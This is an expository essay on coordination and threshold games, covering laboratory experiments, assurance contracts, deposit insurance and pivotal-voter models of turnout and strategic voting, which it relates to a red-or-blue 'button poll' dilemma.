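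Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a player thinks each of the others has a 95% chance of picking 7 and will otherwise pick 1. With one partner, picking 7 earns $1.24 on average. With fourteen others, the chance that they all pick 7 is 49%, so picking 7 earns 69 cents on average, a cent less than the safe action.

Selten's trembling-hand test can't predict this slide, because all seven outcomes in which everyone picks the same number are strict equilibria and so pass the test. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the slide to strategic uncertainty and finds that ideas from evolutionary biology fit it better than the usual refinements of equilibrium.

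### The share a group needs

Most thresholds leave room for a few people to stay out. Kim and colleagues had 150 people play participation games online, in groups of 20 or 10. Joining paid €8 if enough people joined, and staying out gave a chance of winning the same €8 in a lottery. Each person played at four thresholds without learning any results in between. The table shows how many joined.

| Group and safe option | Over 20% needed | Over 40% | Over 60% | Over 80% |
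|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50% lottery | 95% | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 10 people, 50% lottery | 97% | 93% | 70% | 37% |
| 20 people, 75% lottery | 98% | 82% | 50% | 29% |

Halving both the group size and the threshold made no detectable difference, so people seem to have responded to the share of the group needed rather than the number of people. A better safe option reduced joining, most clearly when over 60% of the group had to join. At the highest threshold, groups of 20 with the 50% lottery needed 17 people to join, but on average fewer than nine did.

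Dislike of risk can't explain the reluctance here, because every choice led to either €8 or nothing. Many people joined even when staying out was the better choice under the rule from global games, which assumes that every number of other joiners is equally likely. With a 50% lottery as the alternative and a threshold of over 60%, joining has only a 40% chance of success under that rule, yet 72% joined.

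Part of that optimism may come from the default choice on the screen. Kim and colleagues preselected "Participate", so a player could join by clicking "Continue". They didn't run a version without this default, and players might join less often without it.

### A target with a penalty for missing it

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which thirty groups of six students played a ten-round game. Every student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account. The target for each group was €120, or €20 per student if split equally, which was half of what each started with. If the group reached the target by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, everyone risked losing it all.

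| Chance of losing the money if the group fails | Keeps after paying €20, if the group succeeds | Keeps on average after paying nothing, if the group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Failing to reach the target was sensible at a 10% risk, but half the groups also failed at 90%, when everyone did far better if the group succeeded. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* why success is fragile. At any risk below 100%, it is an equilibrium for nobody to pay anything. The group reaches the target in equilibrium only if it pays in exactly €120 and no player pays more than the risk times €40. At a 50% risk, everyone must therefore pay exactly €20. At 90%, any split of the €120 works as long as nobody pays more than €36, so the players have to agree on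 one of a great many possible splits.

Huynh and colleagues then had language models play the game. Groups in which everyone paid exactly their share often failed because one member stopped paying in the last round, whereas groups that had overpaid could still reach the threshold when this happened. Overpaying wastes money in this game, but extra blue voters in the button poll lose nothing if blue wins.

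### When nobody knows the threshold

Groups do much better when they know the target and can announce their plans. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested forty groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

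The threshold was 150 chips in half the groups. In the other half, it could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel set it after everyone had bought chips. The loss was either fixed at €15 or uncertain, between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Known | Uncertain | 156 | 10 of 10 |
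| Uncertain | Known | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. If the threshold is 150 and nine others buy 15 chips each, a student's own 15 chips cost her €6 and save her €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs her €1 and is worth 20 cents to her, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that the chip pays back. It is worth €2 to the ten students together, so everyone would like the others to buy it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

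Better information about the threshold helps only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg. No group avoided the loss when the possible thresholds ran from 140 to 160, but 40% of groups did when they ran from 145 to 155.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups reach the target. Their 240 participants played a ten-round game like Milinski's, in groups of six. When everyone knew the target was $120, 90% of groups paid in at least that much, compared with 30% when the target could be anything from $0 to $240. With a warning after five rounds that narrowed the range to $84–$156, 40% of groups paid in at least $120, and with one that narrowed it to $108–$132, 70% did. There were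 only ten groups in each version, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Two of the ten groups given the more precise warning paid in the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the target.

An uncertain threshold should do less harm in the button poll, where it only adds to a player's uncertainty about the vote. If she expects a 60% blue share with a standard deviation of 10 points, she needs a concern weight above 0.13 to press blue. If the threshold is also uncertain, centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, she needs a weight above about 0.20.

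### Fear of waste and the wish to free-ride

A villager might refuse to pay for the bridge because she fears losing her coin if it isn't built, or because she hopes to cross it after others have paid. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, separated these motives by removing one at a time. A money-back guarantee returned contributions if the group failed. A fair-share rule made everyone contribute if the group succeeded. If a coin is worth 1 and the bridge is worth 2 to each villager, the payoffs under each rule are as follows.

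| Rule | Pays, bridge built | Pays, not built | Refuses, bridge built | Refuses, not built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Money back | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fair share | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In three experiments, the money-back guarantee worked no better than having no rule, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the guarantee undermines itself because people who expect it to persuade the others also expect the bridge to be built without them, which makes refusing more tempting. Under the fair-share rule, expecting success removes the reason to refuse. The players' stated expectations gave this explanation some support, though Dawes and colleagues think other motives also mattered.

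Selfish players in the button game face the fear but not the temptation. In that respect the game resembles the fair-share game, where people contributed more readily. The guarantee seems to have failed because of free-riding, so its failure is weak evidence about how refunds would work in the button game. The only players with a comparable temptation are those who are mildly concerned about others and would rather someone else pressed blue.

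### Refunds and assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to pay only if enough other people promise too. Suppose a footbridge costs £50, five villagers each value it at £15, and the builder needs £10 from each of them. The table shows what one villager gains or loses.

| Her choice | The other four all sign | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, no refund | +£5 | −£10 |
| Sign, with a refund | +£5 | £0 |
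| Sign, with a refund and £1 extra | +£5 | +£1 |
| Refuse | £0 | £0 |

Without a refund, she should sign only if she is more than two-thirds sure that all four others will. With a refund, signing is never worse than refusing. But if she is certain that someone else will refuse, she gains nothing by signing, so everyone refusing is still an equilibrium. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that a refund rule leads to efficient funding if equilibria like this one are excluded.

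In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying signers a small bonus if the contract fails, as in the third row. Signing is then better whatever the others do. If everyone signs, the organiser never pays the bonus, and could charge each villager £11 and keep the extra pound.

The bonus works this well only when the project needs everyone to sign. If three signatures were enough, a villager who expected three others to sign would gain £15 by refusing and £5 by signing. The organiser must also be able to pay the bonuses and judge correctly what the bridge is worth to each villager. If one villager values it at only £8 and refuses, the organiser owes the other four their bonuses.

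Evidence on refunds is mixed, but more favorable than the experiments of Dawes and colleagues alone suggest. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, found that a money-back guarantee encouraged giving when people could contribute any part of their money instead of all or nothing. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports that a refund policy also raised donations in a field test with 3,000 households during a university's fundraising campaign. Van Huyck and colleagues tried something similar by dropping the charge of 10 cents per number, so that players who picked a high number lost no money if others picked low ones. Soon nearly everyone picked 7, but players went back to low numbers when the charge returned.

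In the button game, nobody would have anything to lose if failed joint action brought a full refund. A partial refund for everyone is less useful than it looks because it doesn't change the concern weight a player needs, just as the 50p for failure didn't in the paid experiment.

A contract would do more if it counted signers' votes as blue when that produced a majority, and as red otherwise. If 5% press blue by mistake and 46% sign, blue gets 51% and everyone lives. If only 40% sign, their votes count as red, and 5% die instead of 45%. An adviser needed an 89% chance of success to justify an ordinary blue campaign that might reach only 45%, but she could recommend this contract at any chance of success, because a failed attempt adds no deaths. However, someone would have to control the buttons to enforce the contract, and nobody in the poll does.

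### Insuring depositors

Deposit insurance is a refund promised by an outsider. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of how it stops bank runs.

Ten people have each deposited £100 in a bank. The bank keeps £200 in cash, lends out £800 and promises £105 to anyone who waits a year. Borrowers will repay £880, but selling the loans today would raise only £400. If at most two people withdraw early, the bank can keep its promise to the rest. If all ten try to withdraw, the bank can raise only £600, so the first six in the queue get £100 each and the last four get nothing.

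Depositors might therefore run from a sound bank only because they expect one another to. If the government guarantees the £105, waiting pays that amount whatever the other depositors do, while running pays at most £100. Depositors who don't need their money early then have no reason to run, so the government pays nothing.

That last step depends on people believing the guarantee. A nearly bankrupt government may not reassure anyone, and a capped guarantee still gives larger depositors a reason to run. Insured depositors also have less reason to care what the bank does with their money, so it may lend more recklessly, and the government will have to pay if the loans go bad.

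Diamond and Dybvig also considered letting the bank stop withdrawals. If this bank announces that it will serve only two people, the others know the loans are safe, so they can wait. This works when the bank knows how many customers will really need cash. If a third person had a hospital bill to pay, they would be unable to withdraw their money.

### When a loss can't be refunded

Insurance can't bring a blue presser back to life, and refunds can't undo some less drastic losses either. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) considers employees who want to criticise their employer but fear retaliation. Once an employee's name is public, returning a deposit won't make her anonymous again. He proposes that an administrator collect signatures privately, publish them together if the group becomes large enough to protect its members, and destroy them otherwise.

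In Cashman's example, one of five employees has already signed a public letter. A second will sign if their name brings the total to at least two, a third if it brings the total to at least three, and the last two only if the total reaches five. When people sign publicly one at a time, the total stops at three, because either of the last two would raise it only to four, even though all five would be safe if they all signed. If an administrator holds the last two signatures and publishes them together, the total rises from three to five. A sixth employee who needs six names can then sign the public letter directly.

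Asking the last two to post their names at noon isn't equivalent, since only one of them might do it. In a large group, the success of such a call depends heavily on how reliable people are. Suppose 200 names would protect everyone who posts, and 220 employees promise to post theirs. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others, an employee who posts her name has less than a 1% chance of being in a group that is too small. If each has a 90% chance, her risk is about 60%.

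The contract replaces that gamble with the risk that a careless administrator, a stolen file or a well-founded suspicion will expose someone before the group is big enough. It also fails if people won't sign even in private, or if an additional name can make the others less safe, as when an extremist joins a moderate petition. It suits statements better than actions, because publishing the signatures completes a statement, while workers who sign up for a strike still don't know who will turn up.

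### Talking and promising

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the reliability of students' non-binding pledges depended heavily on the payoffs. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold and a fixed loss, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, and groups bought an average of 77 chips after pledging about 158. In a questionnaire afterwards, students described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute.

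A promise that costs nothing to make is reliable if the person who made it will want to keep it as long as she expects the others to keep theirs. This was true when the threshold was known, because each student's last few chips saved her €15. In the button poll, a selfish player will keep a promise to press red whatever she expects of the others, but her promise to press blue is unreliable because even the smallest doubt about them gives her a reason to press red.

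Even reliable groups can fail if they leave no slack. Two groups with a known threshold missed it, each because one student bought far fewer chips than she had pledged.

Players can also use communication to settle who should bear the cost. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players in each group of six pay the maximum for three rounds, and the other three pay nothing. When groups then made their own choices without pledges, the players who had paid nothing, and who were therefore richer, still tended to pay less. Allowing everyone to announce pledges made success much more likely, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that even minimal communication helped in a similar game with groups of 3,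 7 and 11.

Eight billion people can't all talk to each other, and promises from strangers online are hard to check, but organisations can partly replace talk in large groups. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of members take part, where each member who takes part gives something up. They find that in a very large group, a simple organisation of volunteers does almost as well as any honest scheme could. But even that organisation can be almost sure to fail, depending on how quickly the fraction it needs falls as the group grows.

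### Choosing in public, one after another

If people press the buttons in turn and everyone can see the count, a player no longer has to guess whether she is pivotal. Take the five-person game, with three blue presses needed, and suppose the first player presses blue by mistake. If the next two press red, the fourth player sees one blue press with only the fifth still to come. She can reason as follows:

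1. If I press blue, the fifth player will see two blue presses.
2. She can then save two people by pressing blue, at no risk to herself, because hers will be the third.
3. If she cares about us at all, she will do it, so I can safely press blue too.

Any positive concern weight is therefore enough if the fourth player trusts the fifth to press blue. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the fifth will press red, she needs a concern weight above 0.11. She needed 0.42 when choices were secret and the others tossed coins. Public choices also prevent pointless sacrifices, because after three red presses blue can't win and nobody else needs to press blue.

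The order of voting matters, though. If the fourth player presses blue by mistake after three red presses, nobody can save her. People who press blue early also depend on those who haven't chosen yet. Suppose the whole world votes in turn, and of the first tenth, 40% press blue and 60% press red. Everyone else might take this as a sign that blue will lose and press red, in which case 4% of the world dies. Some of the people who die might have pressed red if they had voted later.

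Early commitments work best when they can't be taken back and go a long way towards the threshold. Kim and colleagues discuss game theorist Ehud Kalai's measure of how many people must commit before joining is the best choice for everyone else, whatever they expect of each other. In a group of 20 that needs more than 12 people to join, that number is 12. In the university's fundraising campaign, increasing the publicly announced seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal produced nearly six times the contributions. A large gift leaves less money to raise and shows that somebody expects the campaign to succeed.

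When people act in a public sequence, someone has to go first, and in Granovetter's model of crowds, one missing follower can stop everyone who would have joined later. A rich donor can easily afford to lead, but an employee who is the first to criticize the boss may be fired before a second critic speaks. Cashman's contract avoids a public sequence for this reason.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold helps a group because fewer people need to join and more are willing to. In Kim and colleagues' larger groups with the 50% lottery, lowering the threshold from over 80% to over 40% raised the share who joined from 43% to 90%.

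Here is the effect in the button poll for a player who expects only 35% to press blue, with the usual standard deviation of 10 points.

| Threshold | Her chance of dying if she presses blue | Concern weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 1.44 |
| 40% | 69% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.26 |

The first reduction influences her decision the most. Below 30%, her risk keeps falling but the concern weight hardly changes, because her vote becomes less likely to be needed as it becomes safer. The blue pressers as a group still benefit from the lower risk.

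A group can lower its threshold only if somebody has the power to change it. A committee can amend its voting rules, but nobody can change the point at which an ice sheet collapses. In the employees' case, an organiser could publish the letter at 50 signatures instead of 200. But if it takes 200 names to deter the employer, publishing at 50 would expose those who signed without protecting them.

When the threshold is fixed, a group can sometimes set itself an easier intermediate goal. Hurlstone and colleagues report that Milinski and colleagues later added a target that groups had to reach by the middle of the game. Contributions rose before the halfway point, dropped sharply and then rose again. Groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target.

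### Calling for the safe action

Everything so far helps people take the joint action, but a trusted public call can also coordinate them on the safe one. If a hundred competent adults face the two buttons and someone they all listen to says "everybody press red", they can all live without trusting each other. Following a call to press blue means trusting both the caller and everyone else listening.

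Most of the evidence on leaders comes from studies in which they call for something risky. Zhang (2026), in *Mechanisms for Resolving Economic Dilemmas*, ran a laboratory game in which a leader knew how many players secretly wanted to break a social norm, but the players didn't. When those players were a minority, leaders with an ideological stake in change were more willing to endorse breaking the norm, and more players then showed what they really preferred. The effect was stronger when players mostly met others like themselves, which made them less afraid of punishment.

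When joint success pays a bonus, a group that follows a call for safety gives up its chance of that bonus. In the number-picking game of van Huyck and colleagues, a leader who persuaded everyone to pick 1 would spare them the 10-cent result but cost them the chance of $1.30. The button poll has no bonus to give up, so the harm from a call for safety falls on people who press blue whatever anyone tells them.

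A call to press red also has to come early and reach nearly everybody. It can't help people who have already pressed blue, and if it persuades only some of the people about to press blue, it can turn a blue majority into a large minority. Two trusted leaders who disagree could be worse than either one alone. Suppose 5% press blue regardless, 40% follow a leader who recommends blue and 55% follow one who recommends red. Then 45% of the group dies, although at most 5% would have died if everyone else had followed the same leader.

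## Do voters in elections reason this way?

In an election between two candidates, the threshold each side has to beat is the other side's vote count, which nobody knows beforehand. Elections are therefore a good place to test whether people weigh their chance of being pivotal. They roughly do in groups of a few dozen, but there is much less evidence of it in electorates of millions.

### The pivotal-voter model

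In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a matter of costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that a voter's ballot changes who wins, B what she gains if her candidate wins, and c what voting costs her. She should vote if

p × B > c.

Suppose voting takes a voter half an hour, which she values at $5. American election records roughly fit a probability density of 2 for a candidate's vote share at an even split, so the chance that N other voters tie is about 2/N. A coin toss would give her candidate a one-half chance of winning a tie, and her vote makes that win certain. The probability p that her vote changes the result is therefore half of 2/N, or about 1/N.

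| Other voters | Chance of changing the winner | Her own gain must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 20 | $100 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | $50 million |

Hardly anyone stands to gain $50 million from an election, yet millions of people vote. Political scientists call this the paradox of voter turnout. The paradox applies to people who consider only their own gain, since concern for other citizens can make voting worthwhile.

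In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty. A citizen then votes if p × B + D > c. In a large electorate p × B is practically zero, so she votes if D is greater than c. This explains high turnout, but without a separate way to measure D, it would explain any other turnout equally well. The model can still be tested, because it implies that news of a close race should hardly affect turnout in a large electorate.

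Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal pointed out in 1983 that p depends on what other citizens do. If nobody else voted, a single vote would decide the election. Universal abstention is therefore not an equilibrium unless voting is very burdensome, but nearly universal turnout sometimes is. Suppose a town's two parties have exactly 5,000 supporters each and all of them vote. Anyone who stayed at home would turn a tie, settled by a coin toss, into a certain defeat for their party, so everyone votes as long as the burden of voting is less than half of B.

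This equilibrium is very fragile. If one party loses a single supporter, its remaining 4,999 will lose even if they all vote, so they would rather stay home. In a 1985 paper, Palfrey and Rosenthal assumed that voters are unsure of one another's costs of voting. Under that assumption, almost everyone who votes in a very large electorate either has no cost of voting or enjoys it.

### Elections in the laboratory

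Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, tested the model with paid elections among 3, 9, 27 or 51 people, each of whom had a private cost of voting. The larger side had either one more member than the smaller side or twice as many. As the model predicts, turnout fell as the electorate grew and was higher when the sides were nearly equal. The smaller side also voted at a higher rate, an "underdog effect" that the model predicts because members of the smaller side have fewer teammates to rely on.

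The nine-person game shows how the predictions work. Each member of the winning side gets 105 points and each member of the losing side gets 5, while everyone gets 55 after a tie. Costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 55 points. With four people against five, a member of the smaller side can reason as follows:

1. If everyone else follows the equilibrium, my chance of making or breaking a tie is about 51%.
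2. Making a tie raises my payoff from 5 to 55, and breaking one raises it from 55 to 105, so either is worth 50 points to me.
3. Voting is therefore worth about 25 points on average, and I should vote if my cost is lower than that.
4. My cost will be that low about 46% of the time.

Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-person elections with 108 students in Taiwan. In each round, students named the highest cost at which they would vote, and then learned their actual cost.

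| Sides | Voter belongs to | Predicted turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 5 | Smaller side | 46% | 59% |
| 4 against 5 | Larger side | 45% | 52% |
| 3 against 6 | Smaller side | 41% | 52% |
| 3 against 6 | Larger side | 37% | 42% |

Turnout differed between the rows in the predicted direction, but it was higher than predicted in all four. In Levine and Palfrey's nine-person elections, it was close to the prediction. Kuo and Wang suggest that people enjoy winning from the smaller side. If such a win is worth about 17 extra points, the smaller side should vote more often, and the larger side should vote more often in response. This accounts for their data, though they estimated the 17 points from the same data.

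### Do voters know when they matter?

Turnout figures alone can't show whether anyone thought about being pivotal, so Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, asked people directly. In each of seven sessions, two teams of ten students played 20 rounds. A student could buy a token for 18 cents, and everyone on the team with more tokens got $1. The experimenters announced in advance which team would win a tie. They never mentioned voting, so civic duty should not have affected the students' choices.

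In four of the sessions, students also estimated the chance that their own decision would be decisive, and could earn up to 10 cents a round for accuracy. The average estimate was 33%, but their decisions were decisive only 15% of the time. A token is worth much more than it costs if the chance is 33%, but slightly less than it costs if the chance is 15%. The estimates fell with experience but usually stayed too high. A simpler explanation of "decisive" in one session made no clear difference. The most common answers were 0% and 50%, and some of the students who said 50% may have meant they had no idea.

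A student who acted on her own estimate of the chance of being pivotal would have bought a token whenever that estimate was above 18% and never when it was below. Among the students, 52% bought when their estimate was above 18%, and 40% bought when it was below. Beliefs about being pivotal therefore had only a modest effect on what people did.

Duffy and Tavits calculate that the students earned about 8% more by being inconsistent than if they had all acted on their stated beliefs, which would have led them to buy more tokens. One team always shared a $10 prize, so each token bought reduced the twenty players' combined earnings by 18 cents.

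Random mistakes of the kind in quantal response theory might explain some of the excess voting. Levine and Palfrey found too few voters in their small electorates and too many in the large ones, which fits the theory. With B set to 1, Duffy and Tavits write the chance of voting under it as

1/(1 + e^(λ(c − p))),

where λ measures how reliably people choose the better option. They report that Levine and Palfrey estimated λ at about 7. With a cost of 0.18, someone who knows she can't be pivotal would then still vote 22% of the time.

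Levine and Palfrey say that such mistakes can explain significant turnout in very large elections. But as in the button game, mistakes alone can't raise participation above one half, and turnout in many national elections is higher than that.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017), participants were more likely to vote the bigger the lead they predicted for their own side. This is harder to reconcile with the model, in which people have less reason to vote when their side is comfortably ahead, because their votes aren't needed. In the button poll the same behavior would be prudent, because a bigger blue lead makes blue safer to press.

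### Telling people that a race is close

In a real election, researchers can't set the value of winning, but they can change what voters hear about the race. After a rare exact tie in an election for a major office, Enos and Fowler told citizens that an upcoming election would be close (*Pivotality and Turnout*, 2014). A recent tie should be the strongest evidence voters could have that one vote matters, but the message had little effect on turnout.

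Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, ran a larger test with more than 16,000 voters during the 2010 elections for US governors. Some voters saw polls that showed a close race, and others saw polls that didn't. The polls changed people's estimates of how close the race would be, but not whether they voted. A much bigger follow-up in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout.

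A selfish voter who knew the true odds would have ignored these polls too. If a governor's victory is worth $1,000 to her and the news raises p from one in a billion to one in a million, her vote is still worth only a tenth of a cent. But the voters in the first experiment overestimated the chance of a very close result, so the news should have mattered more to them than to a well-informed voter. Riker and Ordeshook's duty term predicts the unchanged turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed beliefs.

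Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, object that some earlier experiments compared a message about a close race with a message about something else, so any difference in turnout could have come from the style of the appeal. Their own messages about closeness did increase turnout. Closeness therefore probably has some effect, but Gerber and colleagues would probably have detected a large one.

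Social pressure has a clearer effect. In *Social Pressure and Voting*, Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017) studied the "Neighbors" mailer, which shows people whether they and their neighbours voted in the past. The mailer raised turnout substantially, especially among people who seldom voted, and turnout was still higher in the presidential election several months later. The mailer makes not voting more embarrassing without raising anyone's chance of deciding the result.

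Local votes should suit the pivotal model better. Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, fitted it to Texas referendums on the sale of liquor. The model predicted turnout fairly well, but it predicted closer results than actually occurred. In the model, supporters of the losing side partly make up for their smaller numbers by voting at a higher rate, and in Texas they apparently did this less than the model predicted. A simple model in which people vote to express an opinion, as fans cheer for a team, fitted better.

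### Reasoning from a tie that may never happen

Someone who understands that only a pivotal vote matters may still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose you and two others vote on the color of a ball drawn from a jar in which nine out of ten balls are red and the rest are blue. You all win a prize if the majority is right. The other two have seen the ball, but you haven't. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each independently has a 50% chance of voting red by mistake.

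The majority is right 97.5% of the time if you vote blue and 92.5% of the time if you vote red, even though red looks like the obvious vote. This is because your vote matters only if the other two voters disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested whether people make inferences like this one. Between 50% and 80% of participants chose badly, depending on the feedback they got. Their main difficulty was learning from a hypothetical event. According to a 2012 draft, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, the mistake persisted after practice and even after hints about being pivotal.

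In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found people more capable of this reasoning. In several variations of a jury game, many participants voted as if they had considered the case where their vote was pivotal, though most failed to do so in another variation. Ward suggests that the other jurors' strategies in that variation were so counterintuitive that people couldn't work out what to infer from a tie.

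The button poll requires less reasoning than the jar does. A tie in the poll shows only that half of the others pressed blue, and the player already knows from the rules what will happen to them. She still has to give weight to a tie, even though she doesn't expect one. If she considers only the most likely outcome, her press seems to save nobody, whichever side she thinks will win.

The rule for pivotal votes is therefore better as advice than as a description of how people choose. As a description, it holds mostly in small groups, where turnout responds to the size of the electorate and the balance between the sides, and people who think they matter more are somewhat more likely to act. Inconvenience matters in real elections too, and Kuo and Wang cite studies in which turnout changed with rain or temperature. But most of the millions who vote in national elections must have some reason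 other than their own expected gain from deciding the result. People who press blue might also be acting out of duty, or expressing what kind of person they are, without estimating the chance of a tie.

### When two candidates split a majority

People who have decided to vote can still face a coordination problem over whom to vote for. Suppose 100 people choose between three candidates, and whoever gets the most votes wins. The table shows how much each result is worth to them.

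| Voters | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who like A best | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 who like B best | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 who like C best | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone votes for their favorite, C wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters prefer either of the other candidates. C is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to each of the others in a two-way race.

If B looks stronger than A, the cautious choice for A's supporters is to vote for B. Voting for A helps them only if enough others do the same, and A would need the votes of eleven of B's supporters to beat C.

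One of A's supporters may be sure of C's 40 votes but unsure how the other 60 will divide. A and B can't tie for first place, since they would need at least 80 votes between them, so she only has to consider A–C and B–C ties. Her gains from breaking an A–C tie in A's favor and a B–C tie in B's favor are in the ratio 10 to 6. She should therefore switch to B if a B–C tie is more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as likely as an A–C tie.

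The next table assumes that her uncertainty about B's vote follows a bell-shaped curve.

| Expected votes for B and A | Standard deviation | How many times likelier a B–C tie is | She should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 29 | 10 votes | 1.2 | Stay with A |
| 31 and 29 | 5 votes | 2.2 | Switch to B |
| 36 and 24 | 10 votes | 3.3 | Switch to B |

A lead of two votes is enough to make her abandon her favorite if her information is good. Switching also gives others more reason to switch. If five of A's supporters switch to B, the forecast moves from the first row to the third, and even A's poorly informed supporters should switch. A small difference at the start can decide which candidate the majority ends up supporting, much as one person's joining point could decide the size of Granovetter's riot.

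### Expectations that make themselves true

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as one in which voters act on their expectations about which pairs of candidates are in contention, and the result confirms those expectations. The example has three such equilibria that matter here.

| Voters expect | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
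| A race between A and C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A race between B and C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A and B equally far behind C | 30 | 30 | 40 |

In the first row, B's supporters think a vote for B would be wasted, and B's total of zero seems to confirm this. In the third row, neither A nor B looks more likely to beat C, so everyone votes for her favorite and C wins. This is a coordination failure for the 60 voters in the majority, because each gets nothing but would get at least 6 in either of the other equilibria.

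Real voters rarely abandon a candidate completely. In New York's 1970 election for the US Senate, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell split the liberal vote, and the conservative James Buckley won. If liberals had coordinated fully, one of the two would have had almost no votes. Myatt (2007) models voters who coordinate only partly. How much they coordinate depends on the candidates' popularity, how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, and how precise their information is. The model fits such elections better than an equilibrium in which one candidate loses all their votes.

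### What polls and past results do

Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, staged elections of this kind in a laboratory and paid participants according to who won. Two groups of equal size together formed a majority, and each ranked the other's favorite second. A third group, larger than either of the other two, favored the Condorcet loser. Participants knew all these preferences, so they were uncertain only about how the others would vote.

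| | Elections the Condorcet loser won |
|---|---|
| No poll or past results to go by | 90% |
| With a poll beforehand | 33% |
| With a poll that put a majority candidate first | 16% |

Without a signal, only some majority voters abandoned their favorite, and some of their switches cancelled out. A poll gave the majority a candidate to rally behind, even though it was non-binding and revealed no new preferences. The last row may slightly exaggerate the poll's influence, since groups whose polls put a majority candidate first may have been better coordinated already.

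Voters also used past results as a signal. In a series of identical elections, majority voters tended to settle on one of their two candidates. With polls, the two candidates often alternated as winners. When a majority candidate did win, it was usually the one listed first on the poll and the ballot. The order of names is unrelated to the candidates' merits, but it can help voters choose the same one.

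In a second study, *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), Forsythe and colleagues compared this system with two others, including approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. By the end of a series, most votes in a group fitted a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium differed between groups. The Condorcet loser still won occasionally under every system, with or without polls.

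Approval voting gives the majority in the example more room for error. If all 60 majority voters approve both A and B, each gets 60 votes to C's 40. But A's supporters and B's supporters can each help their favorite beat the other by approving only that candidate. If more than 20 voters on each side do this, A and B both fall below 40 and C wins.

People in the experiments also seemed to answer polls strategically. A supporter of A who is willing to vote for B still has a reason to tell a pollster she will vote for A, because a poll with A ahead might persuade B's supporters to switch. If everyone does this, the poll shows a tie and helps nobody.

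### Where the election differs from the button game

Voting for the stronger candidate resembles pressing red only in that both are cautious. A vote for B isn't safe, because if too few of A's other supporters also switch to B, C wins and those who switched get nothing.

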